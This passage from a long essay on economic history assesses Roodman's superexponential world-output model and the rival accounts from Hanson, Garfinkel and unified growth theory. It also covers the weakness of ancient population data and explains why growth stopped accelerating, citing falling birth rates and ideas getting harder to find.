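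This probability assumes that the equation is right and that its four constants never change. It also varies between samples, from about 10⁻⁴³ to 10⁻¹⁵⁴. It therefore doesn't measure how confident we should be about the real economy.

The same calculation errs in the opposite direction for the distant past. When Roodman fits the model to the full annual series and starts it in 1 million BCE, the probability that output never becomes infinite is 98%. Output was then $50 million a year, too low for reinvestment to outweigh depreciation. Of 99 simulated histories, 98 decline and never recover. Humanity may have been very lucky, and only the descendants of lucky populations are around to fit such models. It seems likelier, as Roodman also suggests, that the model is seriously incomplete and that the same constants can't describe human societies both before and after language.

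### Errors in the ancient data

The preferred estimates change little if the ancient figures are all too high or all too low. Roodman scaled every GWP figure down according to its uncertainty, which cut the 10,000 BCE figure by nearly two-thirds and left recent ones almost unchanged. B fell to 0.49 and the median date moved to 2050. When he scaled the figures up instead, B rose to 0.62 and the date moved to 2043.

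He also substituted De Long's estimates, which use a different method for early incomes. They end in 2000, so he cut his own series off there too for a fair comparison. De Long's data gave a B of 0.52 and a median date of 2022, while his own shortened series gave 0.60 and 2031.

Those dates are more useful for judging the model as a forecast than for judging De Long's data. Someone who had fitted Roodman's model to his own series in 2000 would have expected the singularity in 2031. Nineteen more years of data moved the date to 2047, so in 2019 the singularity was only three years closer than in 2000.

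### Where the model fits badly

The simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE resemble the real one. Actual GWP mostly stays between their 40th and 60th percentiles. But this is an easy test, because Roodman fitted the model to the same data.

Roodman devised a harder test. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many paths up to that date, and ranked actual output among them. He reports that world output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths that started in 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though by then the data used to fit the model included the early Industrial Revolution. If the model were right, the chance of output exceeding the 90th percentile at three given dates in a row would be 1 in 1,000.

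More recent output ranks low. Roodman describes the observations since 1960 as low in the technical paper, and singles out the four since 1990 in the plain-language account. In the preferred sample, the model passes a formal test of whether the ranks are spread evenly, although Roodman notes that with 35 observations the test may be too weak to detect a failure. The model fails a second test, of whether the ranks are unrelated from one date to the next (p = 0.007). With annual data, it fails both tests.

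To show how the shortfall developed, the table compares actual growth in each decade with the rate the preferred constants imply, given the size of the world economy at the start of that decade.

| Decade | GWP at the start (trillions) | Growth implied by the model | Actual annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | $8.4 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 1970s | $13.8 | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| 1980s | $20.0 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
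| 1990s | $27.1 | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| 2000s | $36.8 | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| 2010s | $53.7 | 5.6% | 3.6% |

In the 1960s, output grew faster than at any other time in the series, and far faster than the implied rate. Growth then slowed while the implied rate kept climbing. The level of GWP therefore stayed near the fitted curve for decades, as population did with von Foerster's formula.

The model also greatly overstates how erratic growth is today. With the preferred constants, a typical shock at the 2019 level of output changes growth by about ten percentage points in a single year. But in Roodman's annual figures for 1950 to 2019, growth never fell below −0.7% or rose above 7.3%. The model uses the same σ and B for the ancient and modern worlds, and they can't fit the fluctuations of both well.

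### Population and income per person

Roodman fitted the same equation to three other series, using data from 10,000 BCE onwards. One was output per person in France, which he used to represent the world's most productive economies because French records are unusually good. Those records include wages paid to the builders of Chartres Cathedral.

| Series | B | Median singularity date, starting from 2019 | Median singularity date, starting from 10,000 BCE |
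|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | 0.55 | 2047 | 1527 |
| Population | 0.56 | 2175 | 1831 |
| World income per person | 1.70 | 2028 | 6822 BCE |
| French output per person | 0.95 | 2065 | 6674 BCE |

The model works about as well for population as for GWP, which isn't surprising, since the two series are nearly the same for most of history. The later date reflects the fall in birth rates since the 1960s.

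The model does badly on income per person. The fitted equations imply that incomes should most likely have become infinite more than 8,000 years ago. An equation with one variable can't easily produce both the long Malthusian stagnation and the abrupt rise that followed it. A realistic model needs at least two variables that affect each other, such as population and technology. GWP growth came mostly from population growth before 1500 and has come mostly from rising output per person since 1950, a large change that the good fit to GWP hides.

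### Growth since 2019

Roodman's data end in 2019, so we can use later years as a small test of his model. If we ignore the random shocks, a singularity in 2047 with a B of 0.55 implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019 and 8.7% in 2026. GWP should have risen by about 43% between 2019 and 2024.

World output rose by about 14% between 2019 and 2024. According to the International Monetary Fund, which was also Roodman's source for the growth rates of the 2010s, output fell by about 3% in 2020, rebounded by 6% or more in 2021 and then grew by between 3% and 4% a year until 2024. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall against the model, but growth afterwards returned to its usual rate instead of accelerating as the model implies.

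Under the model, a shortfall of this size over five years is less than one standard deviation, because the shocks are so large that swings of ten percentage points are normal. A few years of slow growth therefore can't refute it. The stronger evidence against the forecast is that growth has fallen short in every decade since the 1980s and has varied little over that time.

### How much weight does the forecast deserve?

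Tom Davidson, who was Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used the model as a starting point for his own research. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that many simple curves fitted to the same data also predict growth above 30% a year within a few decades. They do so because growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If that pattern continued, the next tenfold rise would come very soon.

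Davidson nevertheless gives more weight to steady growth in near-term forecasts, because the evidence for it is more recent and of higher quality. He gives more weight to the ten-thousand-year pattern the further ahead he forecasts. On these trends alone, he would neither rule out growth of 30% a year by 2100 nor confidently expect it.

In Roodman's model, growth depends on the size of the economy and not on the date, so doublings are a better measure of experience than years. GWP has doubled between fifteen and sixteen times since 10,000 BCE, and about three of those doublings happened after 1960. The recent decades of steady growth are therefore about a fifth of the evidence, even though they are a tiny part of a record that spans twelve thousand years.

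Davidson's other, more fundamental argument is that the loop between output, population and ideas broke when birth rates fell, so we should expect a model that keeps the loop intact to overpredict growth. On this view, the acceleration could return if something else, such as AI, took the place of population. But the forecast would then depend on when that happens, which we can't infer from GWP data.

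A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How does David Roodman’s world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, draws a similar distinction. "TAI" is transformative AI, often defined as AI that raises world growth to 20% or 30% a year. The post advises against using the model to predict when such AI will arrive, because other methods use more relevant information, but considers it useful for answering people who dismiss the idea of such rapid growth as inconsistent with history. This seems the right use for it, because the data show that growth has increased enormously before, which is enough to undermine the argument that it could never do so again.

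Roodman doesn't treat 2047 as a literal forecast either. He points out that his equation assumes innovation is continuous and spreads instantly around the world, whereas real inventions take time to adopt. With these delays, output would become extremely large but not infinite. He accepts that growth has been slower and steadier over the last half-century than the model implies, but he can't tell whether this is permanent. Earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment.

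Roodman's reading of the singularity as a sign of instability depends less on the fitted numbers than on the theoretical result that steady growth is a rare special case. He adds that economists have no equally simple explanation for steady growth. The most plausible one is population growth, but in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at about the same rate. This is a fair challenge to the standard view, but the best-measured part of his own series is also the steadiest, so the case for instability has to rest on older and much less certain data.

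## Can the historical data show that growth accelerated smoothly?

Kremer took most of his early population figures from McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), which Roodman also used. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who also wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones wrote that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often."

### Where the population figures come from

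The Yale economist Timothy Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, compares the atlas with the evidence behind it. McEvedy and Jones admitted having almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and none for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century. For Burma they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet their series starts in 400 BCE. Where they knew nothing about a country, they often based its figures on a neighbour's. They assumed that Afghanistan had half of Iran's population in every year before 1900, and they gave more than a third of all countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000.

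Guinnane mainly criticises research that compares countries. The world total should be more reliable than the country figures because some of their errors cancel out, though errors that McEvedy and Jones copied from one country to another don't. They also let their expectations influence the total. They defended their world figure for 1 CE partly by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought described population growth. So if growth looks steady in their figures for the first millennium, that may be because they assumed it was.

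In their *Atlas of World Population History*, McEvedy and Jones often estimated a place's population from its type of economy and the number of people they thought it could support. This weakens Ashraf and Galor's finding that better technology led to larger populations in pre-industrial societies, because they used the atlas's estimates. Where the atlas gave only a regional total, Ashraf and Galor assumed that every modern country in the region had the same population density. Guinnane tested this method on the United States between 1900 and 1960, where the true figures are available, and found large errors.

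Other databases don't offer an independent check. Toby Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, finds that Maddison relied heavily on the atlas for the years before 1500, and that HYDE is almost identical to it until the twentieth century. McEvedy and Jones themselves relied on estimates from decades earlier, and they based their figures for the time before 10,000 BCE partly on the population density of modern gorillas. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

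The population estimate for 1 CE has the most effect on whether growth appears to have accelerated before modern times. The table uses Roodman's figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 438 million in 1500, and changes only the estimate for 1 CE.

| Population in 1 CE | Annual growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Annual growth, 1 CE to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 112 million (a third lower) | 0.033% | 0.091% |
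| 168 million (Roodman's figure) | 0.037% | 0.064% |
| 252 million (half as high again) | 0.041% | 0.037% |

Growth nearly triples with the lowest figure and slows slightly with the highest. All three figures are within the 75% margin of error that HYDE gives for that date.

### Income before 1500

Estimates of early output depend almost entirely on these population figures. In one series, De Long assumed that income per person stayed near subsistence until 1500. For his main series, he estimated ancient incomes from ancient populations, using the relationship between population growth and income per person in modern data. An error that makes population growth look too fast therefore also makes people look too rich. Like Roodman's series, De Long's can't serve as a second test of whether growth was accelerating before 1500.

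De Long also produced a version in which he multiplied incomes from 1800 onwards by four, to allow for goods that nobody could buy before then at any price. Newberry prefers the version without this adjustment, because four is arbitrary. But the adjustment shows that the size of the industrial revolution depends partly on what we count as output.

### Archaeological and genetic evidence

Radiocarbon dates offer a check that doesn't depend on the atlas. A larger population leaves more charcoal, bones and other remains, so the number from each period is a rough guide to population, once archaeologists have allowed for remains that have decayed.

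*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2015) found that early farming societies in Europe grew no faster than foraging societies in North America at the same time. In the radiocarbon record, the long-term worldwide population growth rate was 0.04% a year for most of the past 12,000 years, the same as the average in Roodman's series between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE.

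If growth really stayed at that rate, it would be a serious problem for the smooth curve. Population rose about 42-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, so with a scale effect (B) of 0.56, Roodman's estimate for population, the growth rate should have risen about eightfold. A constant rate would be just as much of a problem for the idea that farming caused a sudden jump in growth. But an average over thousands of years can hide large changes in the growth rate.

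Genetic evidence seems to favour the jump. Newberry cites a 2011 study in which Gignoux, Henn and Mountain found that farming increased population growth fivefold over earlier hunter-gatherer expansions. However, geneticists estimate effective population size, which depends on how diverse people's genes are. This measure can fall while the total population rises, for example if a farming people wipes out its neighbours and settles their land. Garfinkel had hoped to use such data as a rough measure of growth, but agreed that he probably couldn't after a reader pointed this out.

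### Garfinkel's case against the smooth curve

Garfinkel wanted to test whether the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. This is the case where B is 1, as in Kremer's simple model. The alternative he considered is that the growth rate rose only once, over the few centuries around the industrial revolution. Both hypotheses imply that growth is much faster now than in 1500, so he looked to earlier data to distinguish them.

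He gives the example of a population that doesn't grow before 1700 and then grows by 2% a year. If we fit the superexponential equation to its whole history, we get a B well above zero, even though population size had no effect on growth. Kremer's result for the full record could have arisen the same way.

Garfinkel fitted the equation to the early population figures, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding later dates one at a time. B was significantly below 1, and it did not become significantly greater than zero until about 1750. Using data up to 1700, he got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was significantly above zero for most of the period, but this depended mainly on the very slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without that interval, B was again not significantly above zero until roughly the industrial revolution.

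He also looked at radiocarbon graphs for particular regions. Many show a surge in population, which archaeologists often attribute to intensive farming, followed by a long period with little growth or even decline. This looks more like a series of jumps than a smooth acceleration.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was not persuaded. In his comments on Garfinkel's post, he noted that the surges happened at different times in different regions, and that a smooth process with large random shocks would produce similar graphs. People who change their way of life may also leave more remains even if their numbers don't grow. Garfinkel himself thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for this question. He concluded that we know very little about growth before modern times, and did not claim to have shown that it was steady.

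### Does B have to be 1?

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value and should have tested whether B is above zero. Roodman's own estimate of B is 0.55, well below 1.

Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism". He had begun by testing whether B was 1 and had only partly revised his document. As a clearer standard, he proposed that the estimate of B should not be significantly below 0.5 when based on accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700.

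Garfinkel's own result is borderline by that standard, since his range for data up to 1700 ends at about 0.5. That range also includes zero, so the early figures are compatible with both steady exponential growth and something close to Roodman's curve. His failure to find acceleration is therefore weak evidence that there wasn't any. He also acknowledges that he treated random errors more simply than Roodman did, and that a better treatment might change the result.

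Roodman also objected that fitting a smooth curve to a history with one big jump would leave a pattern in the errors, with growth below the curve for a long time and then above it. Statisticians can look for this pattern, as Kremer did. The objection is a good answer to Garfinkel's imaginary population, but it also counts against Roodman's own model, which fails a test of whether its errors are independent from one date to the next.

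Garfinkel and Roodman also had different aims. Garfinkel mainly wanted to know whether Kremer had explained the industrial revolution, and only data from before it are much use for that. Roodman wanted to extrapolate, so he had no reason to leave out any data. Christiano sides with Roodman. GWP has doubled about eight times since 1500, compared with a little over seven times in the 11,500 years before that, so the two periods are about equally important when measured in doublings. Growth clearly accelerated for most of the period since 1500.

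Garfinkel answers that a single transition spread over several centuries would look much the same as smooth acceleration. He adds that potatoes and maize from the Americas probably caused much of the population growth after 1500. Their arrival was a one-off event, though one could argue that better technology, in the form of better ships, made it possible.

### Two histories that fit the same numbers

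Imagine an economy that historians have measured only five times in 950 years. Its size was 1 in year 0, 2 in year 500, 5 in year 800, 10 in year 900 and 20 in year 950.

One explanation is a smooth curve with a B of 1, where the size of the economy is 1,000 divided by the number of years left until year 1000. Another is that the economy has two parts. The old part starts at 1 and doubles every 500 years. The new part doubles every 50 years but starts so small that nobody would notice it until about year 700.

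| Year | Historians' estimate | Smooth curve | Two parts added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 800 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 900 | 10 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 950 | 20 | 20 | 19.7 |
| 990 | | 100 | 32 |
| 1000 | | infinite | 36 |
| 1050 | | | 68 |

The smooth curve and the two-part economy never differ by more than 15% over the measured period, which is far less than the possible error in real estimates of ancient population. But forty years after the last measurement, the economy on the smooth curve is three times the size of the other. Its growth rises from 2% a year in year 950 to 10% in year 990. The two-part economy grows a little over 1% a year in both years, and its growth will never exceed 1.4% unless a third, even faster-growing part appears.

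The smooth curve has two adjustable numbers (the 1,000 and the year 1000), and the two-part version has four. With only five estimates to match, four adjustable numbers will often produce a good fit. This is a reason to prefer the smooth curve if we know nothing else about the economy, but it would be a poor reason if we could see that a new kind of production had begun.

In the discussion of Garfinkel's paper, the economic historian Anton Howes pointed out that even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because most of the economy was farming. Rapid growth in a small sector can therefore continue for a long time before it noticeably raises GWP.

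### Hanson's growth eras

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) applied this idea to the real economy. He started from De Long's estimates and replaced the oldest ones with newer figures based partly on genetics, which gave him 54 data points over two million years. His preferred version has three eras of exponential growth.

| Era | Doubling time | When it overtook the previous era |
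|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson calculates total output from the output of an old era, x, and a new era, y, as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where a measures how easily one can replace the other. When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. The higher a is, the more abrupt the change between eras. He estimates that a was 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming, which competed for the same land and labour. For the change from farming to industry, his estimate is only 0.09, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories, and industry in turn improved farming.

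This model has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But it has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has at most three, so we should expect it to fit better. An alternative version with four eras and ordinary addition fits almost as well (1.8%). Its third era, between farming and industry, has a doubling time of 58 years and doesn't correspond to anything obvious in history. Hanson thinks it is there only to make the industrial revolution gradual enough.

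Hanson also tested how well the two versions would have forecast the twentieth century from data up to 1900. The four-era version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, because it dated the full arrival of industry to 2060.

Hanson's preferred version instead overestimates growth in this century. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of over 11% a year once industry is fully dominant. In 2020, when the two eras are supposed to be equal, the formula implies growth halfway between their rates, or about 5.5%. Actual growth was 2.9% in 2019. Roodman's model also overestimates recent growth, for much the same reason, because both models fit the earlier acceleration by having it continue.

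Hanson expects a fourth era if the pattern holds. The doubling time fell by a factor of roughly 150 to 240 at each earlier transition, including the one from the evolution of animal brains to the growth of the human population. Another fall of that size would bring the doubling time to 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Depending on how he measures the length of an era, the next one should have begun in 1976 or 1996, or should begin between 2067 and 2120. In a 2008 essay that Econlib (2008) quotes, he gives a doubling time of a week to a month for the next era.

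These figures look precise only because the three earlier transitions happen to be similar, and three cases are too few to establish a pattern. One of them also involves brain size, which isn't a measure of output. Hanson is more cautious in the abstract of his final version, writing that the record "weakly suggests" such an era within a century.

Roodman objects to the sum of exponentials on causal grounds. Taken literally, it implies that every economic revolution was already under way at the start. An industrial sector that had always doubled every 15 years would have existed in 10,000 BCE, with an output of a fraction of a cent that has more than 200 zeros after the decimal point. Roodman wants equations in which the present state of the economy determines how it changes next, but he hasn't found a simple set that produces distinct eras.

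Hanson does suggest a cause, although it is not part of his formula. A new way of growing may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, or each increase in size may give people more chances to discover one. Either explanation would answer much of Roodman's objection. It would also make Hanson's theory more like Roodman's, since a larger economy would tend to grow faster, although growth would speed up in jumps.

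The archaeology of early farming also makes it harder to tell smooth acceleration from sudden jumps. Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model* quotes a report of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan, full of artefacts typical of much later sites. According to the report, many archaeologists now think that apparent revolutions are often due to gaps in the record.

Forecasts of future growth depend only partly on whether past growth came in distinct eras or followed a smooth curve. Roodman points out that if each of Hanson's eras is about a hundred times faster than the last, the era after next would follow within days, which amounts to another singularity. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues in *A note on historical economic growth* that both accounts make an explosion in growth this century plausible, though he considers the case somewhat weaker if there were distinct eras.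 Garfinkel accepts that after two jumps in the growth rate, a third at some point is more likely than not. But he doesn't say when, so a jump in a thousand years would fit his forecast. The smooth curve gives a date, so growth over the last few decades can count as evidence against it.

### A change of regime

In unified growth theory, a gradual cause produces a sudden effect. Oded Galor and David Weil set out an early version in *From Malthusian Stagnation to Modern Growth* (1999). As in Kremer's model, a larger population improves technology faster. For thousands of years the improvements mostly feed more people, so technological progress gradually speeds up but hardly anyone gets richer.

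At some point, technology changes so quickly that education becomes worth its cost, because educated people are better at using new methods. Parents start to have fewer children and spend more on each child's schooling. A better educated workforce then improves technology faster still, which makes education even more valuable. Income per person takes off and the birth rate eventually falls. The equations are the same throughout, but the economy behaves very differently once population and technology pass a threshold.

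On this theory, growth may have accelerated somewhat before the industrial revolution, but extending the same curve through the revolution and beyond would be a mistake, because higher output no longer leads to faster population growth.

Newberry finds a pattern in the data that fits the theory. Population growth seems to have changed twice, at the beginning of farming and around the industrial revolution, while income per person stayed nearly flat until about 1800. This supports the theory less than it appears to, because De Long inferred those flat early incomes from slow population growth.

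The histories of individual countries are better evidence for a change of regime than world totals. Garfinkel notes that the industrial revolution was largely British, although China was about as advanced and had roughly 30 times as many people. If population mattered most, the revolution would more likely have started in China. He also points to how much institutions can hold back growth today. North Korea's growth, for example, has been perhaps a tenth of South Korea's for much of its history. Similar barriers could have held back every country before 1700.

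Energy may have been one of these barriers. Until people used coal on a large scale, nearly all their energy came from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned. But coal made little difference before the nineteenth century, and world growth had been rising since about 1500. Garfinkel favours an explanation by the economic historian Robert Allen that covers both periods. Allen argues that expanding trade raised wages in England, that high wages and cheap coal then made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines, and that invention then sustained itself.

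Christiano replies that the place and exact date of the industrial revolution could be chance. China might have industrialised a few centuries later, and a few centuries is a small error in a model whose random shocks can move the date by 500 years or more. This is a reasonable defence of the smooth curve, but a model with errors that large is little help in predicting whether growth will take off in this century or a later one.

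### What the record can settle

Well supported:

- World output has grown much faster since the industrial revolution than it did over any earlier period of comparable length. No plausible error in the ancient figures could change this.
- Average growth was also faster after 10,000 BCE than before. If the 4 million people alive then had descended from a population growing at 0.04% a year, there would have been only two people about 36,000 years earlier, and humans are far older than that.

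Compatible with the data:

- A smooth curve with a B of about 0.5 and large random shocks.
- Two or three eras of roughly exponential growth.
- A slow build-up that ended in a change of regime.

Undecided:

- Whether growth accelerated at all between 5000 BCE and 1500.
- Whether farming itself made populations grow faster.
- Whether the industrial revolution was the last acceleration or only the latest.

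## Why did growth stop accelerating after about 1960?

World output grew by 5.0% a year in the 1960s, its fastest decade on Roodman's figures, and by 3.1% to 3.9% a year in every decade since. Population growth peaked at roughly 2.3% in 1963 and has since fallen to about 1%.

The table splits output growth into growth in population and growth in income per person. It uses Roodman's estimates, except for the 1980 population, which is Kremer's.

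| Period | Population growth per year | Growth in income per person | Growth in world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 1820–1913 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 1913–1950 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1980 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| 1980–2019 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

After 1980, population growth was about 0.5 percentage points lower than in the previous three decades, and growth in income per person was about 0.6 points lower. Slower population growth therefore directly accounts for a little under half of the slowdown in output growth. Another cause was the end of catch-up growth in countries such as Japan.

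In the United States, with its steady 1.7% a year since 1820, income per person had stopped accelerating long before world output did.

### Richer societies stopped having more children

For most of history, extra output fed more people, some of whom had new ideas. The demographic transition broke the link between output and population growth. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) defines it as "the historic shift towards longer lives and smaller families". Death rates usually fall first, while families are still large, so population growth surges. It slows when birth rates fall too.

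Women had about five children each on average in the early 1950s, according to United Nations data charted in *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022). The average fell to 3.3 in 1990 and is now 2.3, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. A population needs slightly more than two births per woman to replace itself. Jones gives recent rates of 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China, 1.4 for Japan and 1.3 for Italy and Spain.

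World income per person more than doubled between 1980 and 2019, while population rose by about 70%. In a Malthusian world, population would eventually have grown enough to cancel the gain in income.

Economists explain the smaller families in several ways. Many use the trade-off in Galor and Weil's theory between having more children and educating each one better. As wages rise, especially women's, parents give up more income when they spend time on children. When fewer children die, parents need fewer births to reach the family size they want. Some economists also attribute part of Europe's low fertility to its taxes and transfers. These explanations differ on what might raise birth rates again, but in all of them a richer society can have fewer children.

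Higher output can still produce more researchers, because a rich society can afford to educate more people and employ a larger share of them in research. This happened on a large scale after 1950, but it did not make growth accelerate.

### More researchers without faster growth

In Romer's 1990 model, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate of technology. Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this. According to Jones (2002), the share of American workers in research and development (R&D) rose from about 0.25% in 1950 to more than 0.75% by 1993. Even if the workforce had not grown, Romer's model would have implied a threefold rise in the growth rate, which did not happen.

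Jones instead proposed semi-endogenous growth, in which ideas get harder to find, so the number of researchers has to keep growing to sustain technological growth. Technology's long-run growth rate is then λn/β, as in Kremer's general equation, but n is now the growth rate of the number of researchers. If λ is 1 and β is 3, technology grows by 1% a year when the number of researchers grows by 3% a year.

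In this theory, technology can keep accelerating only if the number of researchers grows at an ever faster rate, which was possible while rising output still increased the population. A society can also move more of its workers into research, but only until it runs out of workers to move.

A one-off increase in the research share raises growth temporarily. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, considers an economy where technology is growing by 2% a year and the long-run rate is 1%. Growth takes 14 years to fall halfway back to the long-run rate if β is 3, and 41 years if β is 1. If β is 0.2, it takes about two centuries, so a temporary boost can look like a permanent trend.

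Jones estimates that such boosts produced most of the 2% annual growth in American income per person since the 1950s.

| Source of growth | Percentage points per year | Why it can't continue indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| More education per worker | 0.5 | People can't spend ever more of their lives in school |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share can't exceed 100% |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 | Discrimination can't fall below zero |
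| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 | The share can't exceed 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | It can continue only while population grows |

The figure for education is better founded than those in the last two rows. Americans gained slightly less than one year of schooling per decade during the twentieth century, and a year of schooling raises earnings by 5% to 7%, which gives the 0.5 points for education. Jones attributes the one point of growth left over to new ideas, then splits it between the last two rows by assuming that the labour force grew by 1% a year and that 1% more researchers eventually raise income by a third of 1%. If his figures are about right, growth in income per person would eventually fall to roughly 0.3% a year even if the labour force kept growing at 1%.

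### How much harder ideas have become

Models such as the one in Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* offer another possible explanation for why growth stayed steady as the number of researchers rose. In these models, a larger economy makes more kinds of product and spreads its researchers among them. Each product gets no more research than before, so growth need not accelerate even if ideas are not getting harder to find.

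Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this for individual products and firms as well as the whole economy. They divided productivity growth by the effective number of researchers, which they calculated from R&D spending and the wages of skilled workers. This ratio would have stayed constant if ideas had not become harder to find, but it fell sharply in almost every case they examined.

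One of their cases is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The table gives their results alongside Jones's estimates of β, which assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research (λ = 1).

| Case | Increase in research effort | Growth over the period | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy since the 1930s | about 20-fold | Stable or falling | about 3 |
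| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | Steady at about 35% a year | about 0.2 |
| Major US crops, 1969–2009 | 6- to 24-fold | Yields up about 1.5% a year | 6 to 7 for corn and soybeans |

Moore's law is the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, but it is the mildest case discussed here. Chip density doubled more than 20 times, and each doubling made the next percentage gain only about 15% harder. For the economy as a whole, each doubling of productivity made the next percentage gain about eight times harder.

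Ideas becoming harder to find would probably not have stopped the acceleration without a change in birth rates. A β of 3 is just enough in Kremer's model if land earns a third of income, but if land earns a tenth, β would have to be 10. An eightfold fall in the effectiveness of research is also far short of the 500-fold fall needed in Roodman's main example. The change in birth rates would not have been enough by itself either, because if ideas had become no harder to find, technological progress would have kept accelerating even with slow growth in the number of researchers.

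### Is the problem ideas or markets?

An OECD essay on the debate finds considerable agreement that constant research effort does not produce constant percentage gains in technology. Economists disagree more about why. Bloom and colleagues infer the output of new ideas from productivity, so a good idea that nobody adopts looks like a failure of research.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted patents instead, using 45 years of data on American firms. They found that patents per unit of R&D had risen, and that the relationship between a firm's patent growth and its labour productivity growth had been fairly steady. The part of firms' growth that patents did not account for had declined.

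Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to R&D rose by 50% after 1977, although the increase was not statistically certain. The number of "breakthrough" patents per dollar tripled, which suggests that firms were not just patenting smaller ideas. Breakthrough patents are those whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, a sign that other inventors built on them. The article attributes the slowdown to markets, in which less productive firms have gained ground at the expense of more productive ones.

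This is good evidence against the claim that inventors have run out of ideas, but weaker evidence against Jones's theory. If patents rise in proportion to R&D, and productivity growth depends on the percentage growth in patents, a firm needs ever more R&D to keep its productivity growing at the same rate. The patent data also begin in 1977, after world growth had stopped accelerating, whereas research effort had been rising without faster growth since the 1930s. Worse markets could help explain the disappointing growth of recent decades, but probably not why growth stopped accelerating in the first place.

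### What happens if population shrinks?

The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects that world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, an average growth rate of less than 0.4% a year. It then projects a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, 700 million fewer than the United Nations expected a decade earlier. A quarter of the world's people already live in countries whose populations have peaked.

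Jones's 2022 paper models what happens if the decline continues. If population falls by a constant percentage each year, it eventually produces so few new ideas that income per person approaches a ceiling. He calls this the "Empty Planet" result, after a book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson.

Even Romer's model, in which ideas never get harder to find, has this ceiling. Suppose income per person is growing at 1% a year and population is shrinking at 1% a year. The growth rate in the model is proportional to population, so it also falls by 1% of its value each year. Income per person then levels off at about 2.7 times what it is now.

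The ceiling is lower if ideas get harder to find. Using estimates from Bloom and colleagues, Jones calculates that income would end up only 60% to 90% above its current level. The next table uses his equation, with β = 3 and λ = 1, to compare a shrinking population with a constant one.

| Years from now | Constant population: annual growth | Constant population: income (now = 1) | Population falling 1% a year: annual growth | Population falling 1% a year: income (now = 1) |
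|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0 | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.40% | 1.36 | 0.28% | 1.30 |
| 100 | 0.25% | 1.59 | 0.13% | 1.43 |
| 200 | 0.14% | 1.91 | 0.04% | 1.53 |
| Eventually | approaches zero | no limit | approaches zero | 1.59 |

For the first fifty years, it makes little difference whether population shrinks or stops growing. Economic growth slows sharply either way, because ideas get harder to find and the number of researchers no longer rises to compensate. Over centuries the difference is much larger, since a constant population gets richer without limit.

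A decline of 1% a year is far faster than the United Nations projects for the world this century, but it is plausible for a single country. China's population would fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100, an average of about 1% a year, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). This wouldn't stop growth in China as long as it could adopt ideas from elsewhere, because the ceiling applies to all idea-producing countries as a group.

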